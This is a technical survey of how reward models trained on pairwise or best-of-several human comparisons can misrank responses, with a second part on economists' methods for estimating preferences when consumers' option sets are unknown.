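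Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training raises a response's score when the model predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score when the model predicts too many. At the best fit, leaving the penalty aside, every response y satisfies

average over the pool of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = y's actual average win rate,

where z is a response drawn from the pool. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. The fit matches each response's average but not necessarily its win rate against any particular rival.

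Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses X over Y over Z, and the other 40% rank them Y over Z over X. If the pool contains only X and Y, X wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. When Z is added, X beats it 60% of the time, so X's average win rate stays at 60%. Y still wins only 40% of its comparisons with X, but it always beats Z, so its average is 70%. The reward model now ranks Y first, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. In the best fit, Y's reward is about 0.31 higher than X's, so the model predicts that Y beats X 58% of the time, when X actually wins 60% of their comparisons.

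Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings of the pool, which explains the reversal. The number of places between two responses therefore serves as a measure of how strongly an annotator prefers one to the other. The 40% rank Z between Y and X, which puts X and Y two places apart instead of one. The 60% rank Z below both, which leaves them one place apart. A different third response, W, would have the opposite effect if the majority ranked it between X and Y and the minority ranked it last. X's average would then be 80% and Y's 40%.

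Ranking Y first may be correct. If each step in a ranking is worth one unit of reward, X is worth 1.2 units to the average annotator and Y is worth 1.4, because the people who dislike X put it last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, which critics say rewards blandness. But the comparisons would be the same if the majority thought X was ten units better than Y, and in that case X would be far better on average.

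Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learner can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If mentioning the grants lowers reward by one unit for each of the 80% of users who are well off and raises it by 20 units for each of the others, average reward rises by 3.2 units, but responses that mention the grants win only 20% of comparisons with responses that don't.

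They also prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if individual rewards vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response, under mild conditions on that variation. That assumption is plausible when disagreement comes mostly from careless judgment, but it fails when some responses divide people more than others do, as in the Pell Grant example.

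Developers can also avoid the reversal by changing the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner. This leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. X beats both Y and Z by majority vote, so it stays first whether or not Z is in the pool. However, the method needs several annotators for each pair and treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

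Borda also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would be first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the model, the responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The lower figure reflects the conflict between the two standards, even though the model's input did not include which standard applied to which pair.

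### Near-duplicate responses

Language models tend to give the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the pool contains Y, Z and four paraphrases of X, and annotators are indifferent among the paraphrases.

| Response | Average win rate among X and Y | Among X, Y and Z | Among four versions of X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (each version) | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Y | 40% | 70% | 52% |
| Z | – | 20% | 32% |

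X ranks first again. The paraphrases add no information about preferences, but Y is now compared more often with X, the response that usually beats it.

Procaccia and colleagues call a reward-learning method robust to approximate clones if adding a response nearly identical to an existing one barely changes any reward. They prove that the standard way of fitting rewards lacks this property. They propose instead to weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other in the pool, and to multiply each comparison's contribution to the fit by the weights of both responses. The method measures closeness between embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent texts.

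In one of their examples, the possible responses fill a square and the pool contains three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-copy of one of the corners weighted 0.375. Together, the original and its copy have a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. In an unweighted fit, the pair's combined share of the pool would have risen from a third to a half.

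The proof that the weighted fit is robust assumes that annotators value texts with similar embeddings similarly. This assumption may fail when one word, such as "not", reverses an answer's meaning. The weights also depend on how the developer defines the space of all possible responses. Weighting stops repeated answers from adding to the pool's influence on the ranking, but it does not remove that influence. The original reversal can still occur, because Z is a different answer from X and Y.

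To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. When they added near-duplicates to the data, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores hardly changed. They stress that they built this case to show the problem and that it doesn't indicate how common the problem is. Studies of actual datasets are needed to determine how similar real candidate responses are.

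### Asking for the best of several responses

Similar responses distort the learned rewards more when annotators pick a favourite from a longer list than when they compare pairs. Xu and colleagues describe a population in which 60% like only one kind of response and 40% like only another. Each annotator chooses from two responses of the more popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its votes between the two similar responses, so the three are chosen 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A logit learner then assigns the less popular kind a reward that is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With one response of each kind, the choices would have split 60–40 and the learner would have ranked the two kinds correctly.

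The error comes from the logit's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which also fails for red and blue buses. A starting model that mostly produces the popular kind makes the error more likely, because it fills the lists with responses that split the majority's vote. Xu and colleagues derive how much support the popular kind needs to win. If the starting model produces it 80% of the time and each list has four responses, it needs about 66%. For pairs, the same formula gives 50%, so the majority wins.

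An experiment confirmed the effect in a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated annotators who chose the informative answers about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. After training on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance, favouring the GPT-3.5 answers.

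Most developers use pairs, which protects both DPO and the usual method of training a reward model first, but not every method. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, which tries to reproduce the variety of people's preferences. When it learns from pairs with a 60–40 split, it makes each popular response 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. If there are 10 popular responses and 100 unpopular ones, the popular ones have a total probability of 15/115, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

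Developers who use longer lists could ask for a full ranking and break it into pairs. In the example, 60% of people would then rank both popular responses above the third, and the learner would recover the right order. Asking only for the top choice and turning that into pairs would not help, since the unpopular response would still beat each popular one by 40 to 30.

### How much average reward can be lost

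A wrong ranking does little harm if the top responses are almost equally good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the harm by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average reward the language model could give its users to the average reward it gives after training. They assume that each user has a reward between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those rewards, with the same β for everyone.

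The table gives their results for unlimited data and large β. Standard reward learning here means fitting one reward function and then optimizing it, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The results for standard reward learning also apply to DPO.

| Situation | Standard reward learning | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model may depart freely from the starting model | Between about β and β²/4 | About β/2 |
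| The trained model must stay close to the starting model | Can grow exponentially with β | About β/2 |
| The choice of one response affects which response it meets | No limit | About β/2 |

Some loss is unavoidable because strong preferences have too little influence on win rates. Suppose that 99% of the time, people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 (β ≈ 4.6). This preference moves the choice probability 49 percentage points away from an even split. If the probability kept rising as fast as it does for slight preferences, the shift would be 115 points, or 2.34 times as large. A large group with a faint preference against a response can therefore cancel out a small group that loves it. Every pair then splits evenly and the learner cannot tell the responses apart, though one of them has 2.34 times the average reward of the others. If each user makes only one comparison, no method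 can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 for large pools.

The exponential loss arises when the pool differs from what the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly every comparison involves a response c that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits comparisons with c accurately but fits the comparison between the other two responses, a and b, poorly. Because the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, it can realistically produce only a or b, and it produces the worse one. This construction does not apply when the pool comes from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case.

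#### Why correlated pairs remove the limit

Pairs are correlated if, for example, new responses are mostly compared with the current favourites. Gölz and colleagues use this correlation in an example with a chain of responses and three equally large groups of users. The first response gives every user a reward of 1/3. Each new response gives no reward to the group that got the most from the previous one, and raises the reward of each of the other two groups by less than half of what that group lost. Two groups prefer the new response and one strongly prefers the old one, but the strong preference counts for too little to offset the other two, so the new response wins slightly more than half the time.

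With β = 5, the average reward falls from 0.333 to 0.325, 0.305 and 0.265, and approaches zero as the chain grows. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, each response beats the one before it, so the reward model ranks the last one highest. Since the last response can be worth almost nothing, distortion has no limit. Direct comparisons would reveal the mistake, because the first response would beat a nearly worthless one about 84% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

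Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward function. It looks for a policy (a rule for generating responses) that wins at least half its comparisons on average against every other permitted policy. Such a policy always exists, as the equilibrium of a symmetric game in which two players each choose a policy and try to beat the other. A policy with much less average reward than the best permitted policy would lose to it more than half the time, so when β is 4.6, the equilibrium policy's average reward is at least 1/2.34 of the highest achievable.

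The method uses the win rate of each pair, however rarely that pair occurs, so the responses at the end of the chain cannot distort its result. This guarantee depends on knowing the win rates. With finite data, the possible error grows as the rarest comparisons get rarer, and a developer with almost no comparisons between the first and last responses would have to estimate the result. Nash learning is also not always better. With X, Y and Z, it always chooses X, which beats both of the others, although Y has a higher average reward when the reward gaps between adjacent responses in each ranking are equal.

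Gölz and colleagues point to Chatbot Arena as a possible real case. On this website, users compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the site ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. It showed new and highly ranked models more often than others, which is a form of correlated sampling. The researchers do not show that this distorted the ranking.

### What pairs cannot reveal

A developer may want to know which preferences go together, as well as which response wins. If everyone who likes A also likes B, a service that offers A gains little by adding B, and would do better to add something for people who like neither.

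*Learning Correlated Reward Models* shows that anonymous pairwise choices do not reveal how people's rewards for different responses are correlated. The paper assumes that these rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution, so the rewards for each response form a bell curve and may be correlated with the rewards for other responses. With three or more responses, any such population has the same pairwise win rates as infinitely many others with different correlations.

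Suppose, for example, that A, B and C have the same average reward. Every pair then splits 50–50, however the rewards are correlated. When people choose the best of all three, each response wins a third of the time if people's tastes for the three are independent and equally variable. If A and B appeal to the same people almost equally, C wins about half the time and A and B about a quarter each, like the car and the two buses. The paper proves that, for any number of responses, best-of-three choices identify all the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale.

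This does not contradict Xu and colleagues. A longer list misleads a learner that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives because similar options split the vote, but a learner that allows for vote-splitting can use it as evidence of how similar the options are.

The theorem covers choices pooled without recording who made them. A developer who records several comparisons by the same person can check whether people who prefer A to C also prefer B to C. Learning from best-of-three choices may take a lot of data. The number of choices that the paper proves sufficient grows with the square of the number of responses and with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses. A better proof might lower that number considerably.

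The best-of-three model made modest gains on real data. On one dataset of sushi rankings, it predicted 68% of held-out choices, compared with 66% for a logit model. On film ratings and jokes, the two were almost equal. The models did produce different short menus of two kinds of sushi. The logit menu had fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to similar people, while the best-of-three menu had ordinary tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides people, but those who like it tend not to like tuna.

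### Differences that annotators miss

Even annotators who want the same things may not notice the same things. Xing adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds of a choice equal

η + b × (difference in reward),

where b measures how well annotators notice the difference in a particular pair and η covers habits such as favouring the first answer. Xing's reward is the value annotators would assign after careful thought. A 50–50 split can then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people spot.

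If b is the same for every pair and there are no such habits, inattention only shrinks all the estimated rewards by the same factor. But attention that varies between pairs can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is worth 2 to everyone, B 1 and C 0. Annotators easily see that B is better than C but struggle with the other two pairs. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The better response wins most of the comparisons in every pair, but B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the reward model ranks B first.

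These win rates resemble those for X, Y and Z, and would match them exactly if a fifth of the majority in that example preferred Z to Y. The same data could therefore come from people who disagree or from people who agree but overlook things. The second response might well be better on average if people disagree, but it is worse for everyone if they agree and overlook things. Xing proves more generally that if habits can differ from pair to pair, any reward function can fit the win rates with suitable values of η and b, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot identify the right one.

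Attention also affects how many comparisons a learner needs. Xing shows that halving b roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which of two similar responses is better. An annotator who misses the difference altogether provides no information about it.

Measuring response times as well as choices may help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other, but response times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. It is less clear whether response times would separate close calls from hidden errors in written answers, since a reader who overlooks an error may answer quickly.

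#### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Uneven attention usually makes choices fail the loop test, so Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, treating language models rather than individual answers as the items. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model had a single true score and loops arose only by chance. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result on the same pairs was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing also notes that disagreement among users, or differences among their prompts, could produce loops without any inattention.

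The loops were statistically detectable but small. Giving each model a single score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and part of that loss was due to chance. If a single score fits this well, adding or removing other models from the pool should rarely change the order of two models unless their scores are already close. This is the best evidence available here that reversals like that of X and Y are infrequent.

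This evidence is limited, however, because each model's record averages hundreds of votes on different prompts, which can hide disagreement about the answers to one prompt. A good fit also does not show that users share a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable using a population that splits evenly on every pair of responses. A single score fits these votes perfectly, even though one response has a much higher average reward than the rest.

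### From ideal pools to real ones

Most of these proofs assume that the win rate of every pair is known. A developer with only one vote on each pair of newly written answers does not know these rates and so cannot run the loop test. The reward model has to estimate them from similar texts, and its errors could either hide the effects of the pool or add to them. The Borda theorem also assumes that the model can give every response an independent score. The network cannot do this, and Halpern and colleagues treat that limit as a separate source of failure.

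The effect on users also depends on how strongly the final stage of training optimizes for reward. Halpern and colleagues note that strong optimization can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in how often a language model gives each response. If the optimization is weak, the language model may produce both X and Y fairly often even when the reward model ranks them in the wrong order.

The experiments on text do not measure how common reversals are, because Xu and colleagues and Procaccia and colleagues each used a single prompt, a language model in place of human annotators, and a mixture of responses they designed themselves. A direct test would take prompts from a real dataset, collect repeated human votes on every pair in a pool, and refit the reward model after adding or removing responses. Even that test would miss reversals caused by responses left out of the pool. If the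 pool contained only X and Y, the weighted fit would rank X first, and no one could tell from the votes that adding Z would reverse the order.

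## Estimating preferences from purchases when the options considered are unknown

An economist with a shop's sales records knows what each customer bought and perhaps what the shop stocked, but not which products had sold out that day or which ones the customer noticed. Developers who collect comparisons don't have this problem, because they know which two responses each annotator saw. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1970s, and their solutions differ mainly in what they assume about the options people considered.

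### Two explanations for every sale

In 1977 the economist Charles Manski divided a choice into two steps. A person first arrives at a set of options and then chooses from it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, write the probability of buying product j as

P(j) = Σ π(C) P(j | C).

The sum runs over every set C that contains j. π(C) is the probability that the person considers exactly that set, and P(j | C) is the probability of choosing j from it. If everyone considers every product, only one term remains and the formula becomes an ordinary choice model.

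Sales figures show only the total. Suppose a shop stocks two teas, A and B, and A accounts for 80% of sales. Each row below fits that 80% share equally well. The last column gives A's reward minus B's under the logit rule with β = 1.

| Consider only A | Consider both | Choose A when considering both | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 20% | −1.39 |

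People prefer A in the first row and B in the last, so not even the sign of the reward gap between A and B is identified. More sales data would measure the 80% more precisely but would not show which row is correct.

Every method has to add an assumption, because price changes alone can't separate people's preferences from the sets of products they considered. If B's price falls and its sales rise, people who already considered B may find it better value, or the sale sign may have drawn other people's attention to it. The number of possible sets also grows quickly, from 31 for five products to 1,023 for ten, and the probability of each set may depend on prices.

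### Modelling what people notice

The most direct approach is to model which products a person considers and estimate that model together with preferences. Swait and Ben-Akiva (1987) and Goeree (2008) used models in which a person notices each product independently, with a probability that depends on the product's characteristics. For ten products, this requires ten probabilities, one for each product, instead of 1,023, one for each non-empty set of products.

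The researcher still has to separate whether shoppers noticed a product from how much they liked it. Economists usually do so with an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some variable affects noticing but not liking, or the reverse. Goeree studied personal computers in the United States, where no shopper could know every model on sale, and assumed that advertising affects which computers people know about but not how attractive they are, while price affects how attractive a computer is but not whether people notice it.

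Both assumptions could be wrong. Advertising may persuade as well as inform, and shoppers may search harder when there is more money to save. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested similar assumptions from an earlier study of health insurance, such as that age affects attention but not preferences, and often rejected them. Models that made these assumptions still gave similar estimates of how many people were paying attention.

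Researchers sometimes collect direct evidence by asking shoppers which products they considered or by tracking their eyes. Eye tracking records where people looked, which is related to but not the same as what they considered.

### Estimating from part of a known set

McFadden proved in 1978 that a researcher who knows the full option set can estimate a logit model from a small part of it. This helps with choices such as where to live, where the full set may contain many thousands of homes. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) set out the conditions in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*. The smaller set, D, must lie inside the real option set and include the option the person chose. For every other option in D, there must also have been some chance that the researcher would use D if the person had chosen that option instead.

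The researcher then adds a correction term to each option's reward:

ln Pr(D | j),

where Pr(D | j) is the probability of ending up with D when the person chose j. If this probability is the same for every option in D, the correction terms cancel and the researcher can ignore them. This is the case if the researcher keeps the home a family chose and adds nine others at random.

Suppose the probabilities differ for the earlier options A, B and C, which have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The researcher keeps two options for each choice, always pairing a choice of A with C but pairing a choice of C with A only half the time. The records for the pair A and C therefore lack half the choices of C. People choose C over A at odds of 7.4 to one, but the odds in these records are 3.7 to one, which implies a reward gap of 1.31. The correction adds ln 1 = 0 to A and ln ½ ≈ −0.69 to C, and the estimated gap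 returns to 2.

McFadden's result depends on the independence of irrelevant alternatives because the researcher removes options from the set. When this assumption holds, omitting options that people considered only makes the estimates less precise, whereas including options they did not consider biases them. The correction term does not remove this bias because it accounts only for the researcher's sampling. For logit models and large samples, this supports Jonnavittula and Losey's advice to robot designers to err on the side of a small option set.

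### Using past purchases as the option set

A researcher who doesn't know the real option set can still use McFadden's result by finding a smaller set that certainly lies inside it, which Crawford, Griffith and Iaria call a sufficient set. In a 2021 survey, they proposed building this set from the same person's past purchases. Someone who bought a product last month evidently knew about it, and the product is still in their option set as long as they haven't forgotten it or lost access to it. The method doesn't require a model of how people notice products.

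In 2022, Guevara pointed out a mistake in the 2021 version. Suppose people buy chocolate bar 1 nine times out of ten and bar 2 otherwise, and the researcher sees two purchases per person. For someone who bought bar 1 and then bar 2, the method compared this sequence with all four possible sequences: 1–1, 1–2, 2–1 and 2–2. But someone who bought the same bar twice would have had a sufficient set containing only that bar, and a choice from a set of one carries no information. Only the records of people who bought each bar once are therefore informative. Each bar accounts for half the purchases in those records, so the estimated reward gap is 0 instead of 2.2.

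This breaks McFadden's condition, because the sequence 1–1 could never have led the researcher to use the four-sequence set. Guevara proposed additional assumptions to fix this. Crawford and colleagues instead changed the definition of a sufficient set to require that every sequence in it generate that same set. In the example, 1–2 may then be compared only with 2–1. A preference for bar 1 doesn't make either sequence more likely than the other, so comparing them can't show which bar people like better. It can still show how people respond to prices if, for example, bar 2 was cheaper on the second occasion.

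One of the corrected methods uses only repeat purchases, and compares each with everything the person had bought up to that point. It therefore excludes first purchases, even though these may be the most informative about a person's unmet needs.

Crawford and colleagues re-estimated a model of how people buy chocolate to eat outside the home. Assuming that shoppers considered every product, they estimated an average price coefficient of −1.74. The estimate was −0.60 when they limited each person's option set to what that person had bought in the previous year. The apparent effect of advertising also shrank. A one-standard-deviation increase in advertising raised the value of a bar by 52.5 pence with the full option set and by 25.9 pence with the restricted one. The average bar cost 58 pence.

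These figures differ little in substance from those in the 2021 survey, and in simulations the faulty sets did no worse than a valid one. The mistake made little difference in these cases, but the two-bar example shows that it can be serious.

### Learning the option set from repeated choices

Past purchases can also reveal people's option sets. A brand that many people buy, but each only occasionally, is probably often considered and seldom preferred. If only a few people buy it but they do so repeatedly, most people probably never consider it. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) formalize this intuition by proving that three or more choices per person can identify both how common each option set is and how people choose from it.

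The proof doesn't require the logit model, and it allows people with different option sets to have different tastes. It requires that each person's option set stay the same throughout, and that their choices be independent of one another given that set and their observed characteristics. It also requires either few possible option sets or many purchases. With five brands and three purchases per household, the method can recover at most five of the 31 possible sets in each market. With 11 purchases per household, it would be safe to allow for all 31.

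Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to breakfast cereal, using three consecutive purchases by each of 47,509 American households. They estimate that about 70% of households considered four or five of the five brands, and about 16% considered only one. Accounting for which brands households considered changed the estimated response to prices. In the largest market, a model in which everyone considers every brand predicts that a 1% rise in Quaker's price would reduce its sales by 2.4%, compared with 0.7% using the estimated option sets. For General Mills, the two figures are 2.3% and 1.4%.

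The estimated sets are less certain than these figures suggest. The 34 markets averaged about 1,400 households. In Aguiar and Kashaev's simulations with 2,000 households, the method found all five option sets in 64% of runs when the sets were small and simple, but in only 29% when each set contained the one before it. Even in the harder case, it found about four of the five on average.

More fundamentally, strong dislike can look like inattention. The method's first stage treats a brand as outside a group's option set if the group would buy it less than 1% of the time. A household that knows all five brands but strongly prefers one could therefore be classed as considering only that one. Scobee and Sastry could tell an obstacle from a dislike because they had first watched people cross the empty room, but there is no such baseline for cereal shoppers.

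### Settling for a range

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that everyone's option set contains at least a certain number of options. The sets can depend on preferences in any way, and the method reports every preference estimate that is consistent with the data under some pattern of option sets. The minimum has to be at least two, because if people might have only one option, their preferences can't be inferred from their choices.

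The researchers studied 111,890 households that bought car insurance from an American company. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a repair bill that it pays itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. The researchers assumed that every household considered at least three of these options. A household therefore failed to consider at most two, so its choice was at worst its third favourite of the five.

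The result is a range for how much people dislike risk. Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that a household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss of $100 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Models that specify how option sets form give much narrower ranges. The extra payment is $115 to $117 if all sets of a given size are equally likely, and $211 to $216 if households notice each deductible independently. These ranges are narrow because of what each model assumes about option sets, and the two assumptions give answers almost $100 apart.

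The data show more clearly whether people considered every option. Barseghyan and colleagues calculate that at least 76% of households must have considered only some of the five deductibles. For this figure, they also assume that the number of options a household considers is unrelated to its taste for risk.

Much of the evidence comes from the $200 deductible. The company charged as much to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as from $200 to $100. A household willing to pay that amount for $50 of extra cover should be even more willing to pay it for $100. For virtually every household, then, either $100 or $250 was a better choice than $200. Yet 15.2% chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. The logit model's random mistakes cannot produce this pattern, because they still leave the better options more popular. The pattern makes sense if many households never considered the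 better option.

The calculation assumes that households weigh costs and risks consistently, but some may have thought $200 a reasonable sum without working out what it cost. A limited option set can also have several causes. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that sales agents may have quoted different deductibles to different customers, so that some households lacked an option, or that households with little cash may have ruled out high deductibles, which they had good reason to do.

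### Reading inattention from asymmetric price responses

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use the fact that, in ordinary choice models, the effect of product A's price on product B's sales equals the effect of B's price on A's sales when everyone considers every product. Inattention can break this symmetry. In the logit model, for example, each effect equals people's sensitivity to price multiplied by the market shares of both products if everyone considers both. The symmetry holds for a wide class of models, as long as a dollar matters equally whichever product a person buys.

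Suppose customers keep last year's insurance plan, the default, unless something prompts them to compare plans. 20% of customers compare, and half of them choose the one rival plan, which gives it a 10% share. Among people who compare, a $10 change in either plan's price moves 2.5% of them from one plan to the other.

1. If the rival's price rises by $10, the default gains 2.5% of the 20% who compare, or 0.5 percentage points.
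2. If the default's price rises by $10, the rival gains in the same way, but the increase also prompts more people to compare, say 22% instead of 20%.
3. The rival's share is now 52.5% of 22%, or 11.55%, a gain of 1.55 points.
4. The two gains differ by 1.05 points. Dividing by the rival's original share of 10% gives 10.5%, close to the true 10% increase in the number of people paying attention.

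For very small price changes the calculation is exact. In symbols, if μ is the probability of comparing plans, p₀ and s₀ are the default's price and share, and p₁ and s₁ are the rival's,

∂ ln μ / ∂p₀ = (∂s₁/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p₁) / s₁.

This gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would be attentive if the default became expensive enough, and add up the changes from the current price to that point. Real data rarely include such extreme prices, but two different prices for the default are enough if attention follows a logistic curve.

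They prove similar results for models in which people notice each product independently, and for a hybrid in which people first start paying attention to the choice and then notice only some of the products. In all these models, price can affect both attention and reward, so the method does not need Goeree's exclusion restrictions. But it does require that unobserved influences on attention be unrelated to unobserved influences on reward, and that a product's price affect attention to other products only in limited ways.

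The method also detects inattention only when it varies with prices or other characteristics. If a fixed 30% of shoppers have never heard of a product and no price change would make them notice it, sales still respond symmetrically to price changes and look exactly like those of a less popular product.

#### A test with known option sets

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method on 149 Yale students. Each student had $25 and made 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. For each choice, the screen showed a random selection from ten goods at random prices. Five of the goods appeared less often than the others, and every good was more likely to appear when its price was high. The researchers carried out one of each student's choices.

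The researchers then estimated preferences as if they did not know what had been on the screen. The price coefficient measures how much reward changes with each extra dollar.

| Estimate | Price coefficient |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, using the goods actually on screen | −0.173 |
| Assuming students considered all ten goods | −0.054 |
| Consideration model, fitted by maximum likelihood | −0.196 |
| Consideration model, fitted by matching price asymmetries | −0.157 |

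The model that assumed full consideration estimated price sensitivity at less than a third of its true value. Expensive goods were on screen more often, so students bought them more often, and the model attributed these purchases to low price sensitivity. It also undervalued the goods that seldom appeared. The benchmark estimated the reward of one such good at 0.37 above that of a common good, but the full-consideration model estimated it at 1.41 below. The learner that counted option C as available made the same error when it treated C's absence as a series of refusals.

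The consideration model got the sign right for that product, but its estimate of the gap ranged from 0.61 to 1.47 depending on the fitting method. This uncertainty is appropriate because there is little evidence about how much people like rare goods.

The test shows that the method can separate availability from preference when real people make the choices. It is weaker evidence about real shops, because the researchers generated the option sets with the same kind of model they later fitted. However, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite another laboratory experiment in which people's own patterns of attention were consistent with noticing each option independently of the others.

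No general rule predicts the direction of the error. Assuming full consideration made the students look less sensitive to price than they were. In the chocolate data, the same assumption made shoppers look almost three times as sensitive to price as they did in the estimate based on a year's purchases. An analyst therefore can't correct a conventional estimate by always adjusting it in the same direction.

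#### Switching people to cheaper insurance

The method's main application is Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to older Americans. In a sample of 79,286 people who chose among about 12 plans on average, 93.7% kept the plan they had the year before. They might have stayed because switching takes effort, such as learning which drugs a new plan covers, or because they didn't look at the alternatives.

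People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of rival plans, which suggests inattention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that only 15% of people considered any plan other than their own in a given year. If we assume that everyone considered every plan, the lack of switching implies a cost of $1,224 for getting used to a new plan. Allowing for inattention reduces that estimate to $287.

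The difference matters for a proposal to move people automatically to the cheapest plan and let them opt out. Under full consideration, everyone would notice the move and switch back to their old plan, so the policy would have no effect. In the model with inattention, 96% of those moved would stay, but this wouldn't show that they prefer the new plan, because most of them wouldn't be comparing plans.

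The cheapest plan would save the average person $286, but getting used to a new plan costs almost exactly as much. Allowing for differences in quality and financial protection, the average gain from moving everyone is only $46. Moving only the 24% of people whose savings exceed the cost of changing raises the average gain to $114 across the whole sample, or $479 for each person moved.

The targeted policy also does better under pessimistic assumptions. If the move prompted everyone to examine their plans, at a cost of $200 each in effort, moving everyone to the cheapest plan would make the average person $177 worse off, but the targeted policy would still produce a small gain. These are simulations of a policy that no one had tried, and they hold insurers' prices fixed. Insurers might respond by cutting both the price and the quality of a plan to attract people who are moved automatically.

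### What each method has to assume

| Method | Main assumptions | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Goeree's consideration model | People notice each product independently; advertising affects only noticing, and price affects only reward | Preferences and consideration |
| Sufficient sets (Crawford and colleagues) | Choices follow the logit model; products a person bought before are still in their option set | Preferences, mainly from repeat purchases |
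| Repeated choices (Aguiar and Kashaev) | Option sets stay fixed; a person's choices are independent given their set; few possible sets or many purchases | Preferences and option sets |
| Bounds (Barseghyan and colleagues) | Everyone has at least a known number of options; preferences have a specified form | A range for preferences |
| Price asymmetries (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl) | Attention responds to prices in restricted ways; unobserved causes of attention and preference are unrelated | Preferences and consideration |

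The choice among these methods depends on which assumption is most believable in a given market. A supermarket with loyalty cards has the long purchase histories that sufficient sets require. In a market where people buy once, such as car insurance for new customers, the data may support only a range. Where two methods are feasible, their assumptions differ enough that agreement between them would be more convincing than a precise estimate from either.

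### When people's tastes affect what they see

Knowing the option set exactly does not remove option-set confounding. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. A quarter are cat people, who choose a cat three times out of four and a dog otherwise. The rest are dog people, with the opposite preferences. Nobody chooses a fish. Overall, 62.5% of the population would choose a dog whether or not fish were available.

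Now suppose that everyone always sees cats and dogs, but cat people also see fish a quarter of the time and dog people see them three quarters of the time. Among those who see only cats and dogs, half are dog people, and 50% choose a dog. Among those who see all three, 90% are dog people, and 70% choose a dog. An analyst who cannot tell the two types of people apart would conclude that adding fish makes dogs more attractive.

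Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if every individual follows the logit rule. They construct a given pattern by matching each possible option set with its own type of person, who has whatever preferences the pattern requires and is the only type to see that set. Researchers therefore cannot tell from choice data alone whether adding an option changed people's preferences or whether different people saw the larger set. The problem disappears if everyone has the same preferences, or if what people see is unrelated to what they like.

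#### Corrections from causal inference

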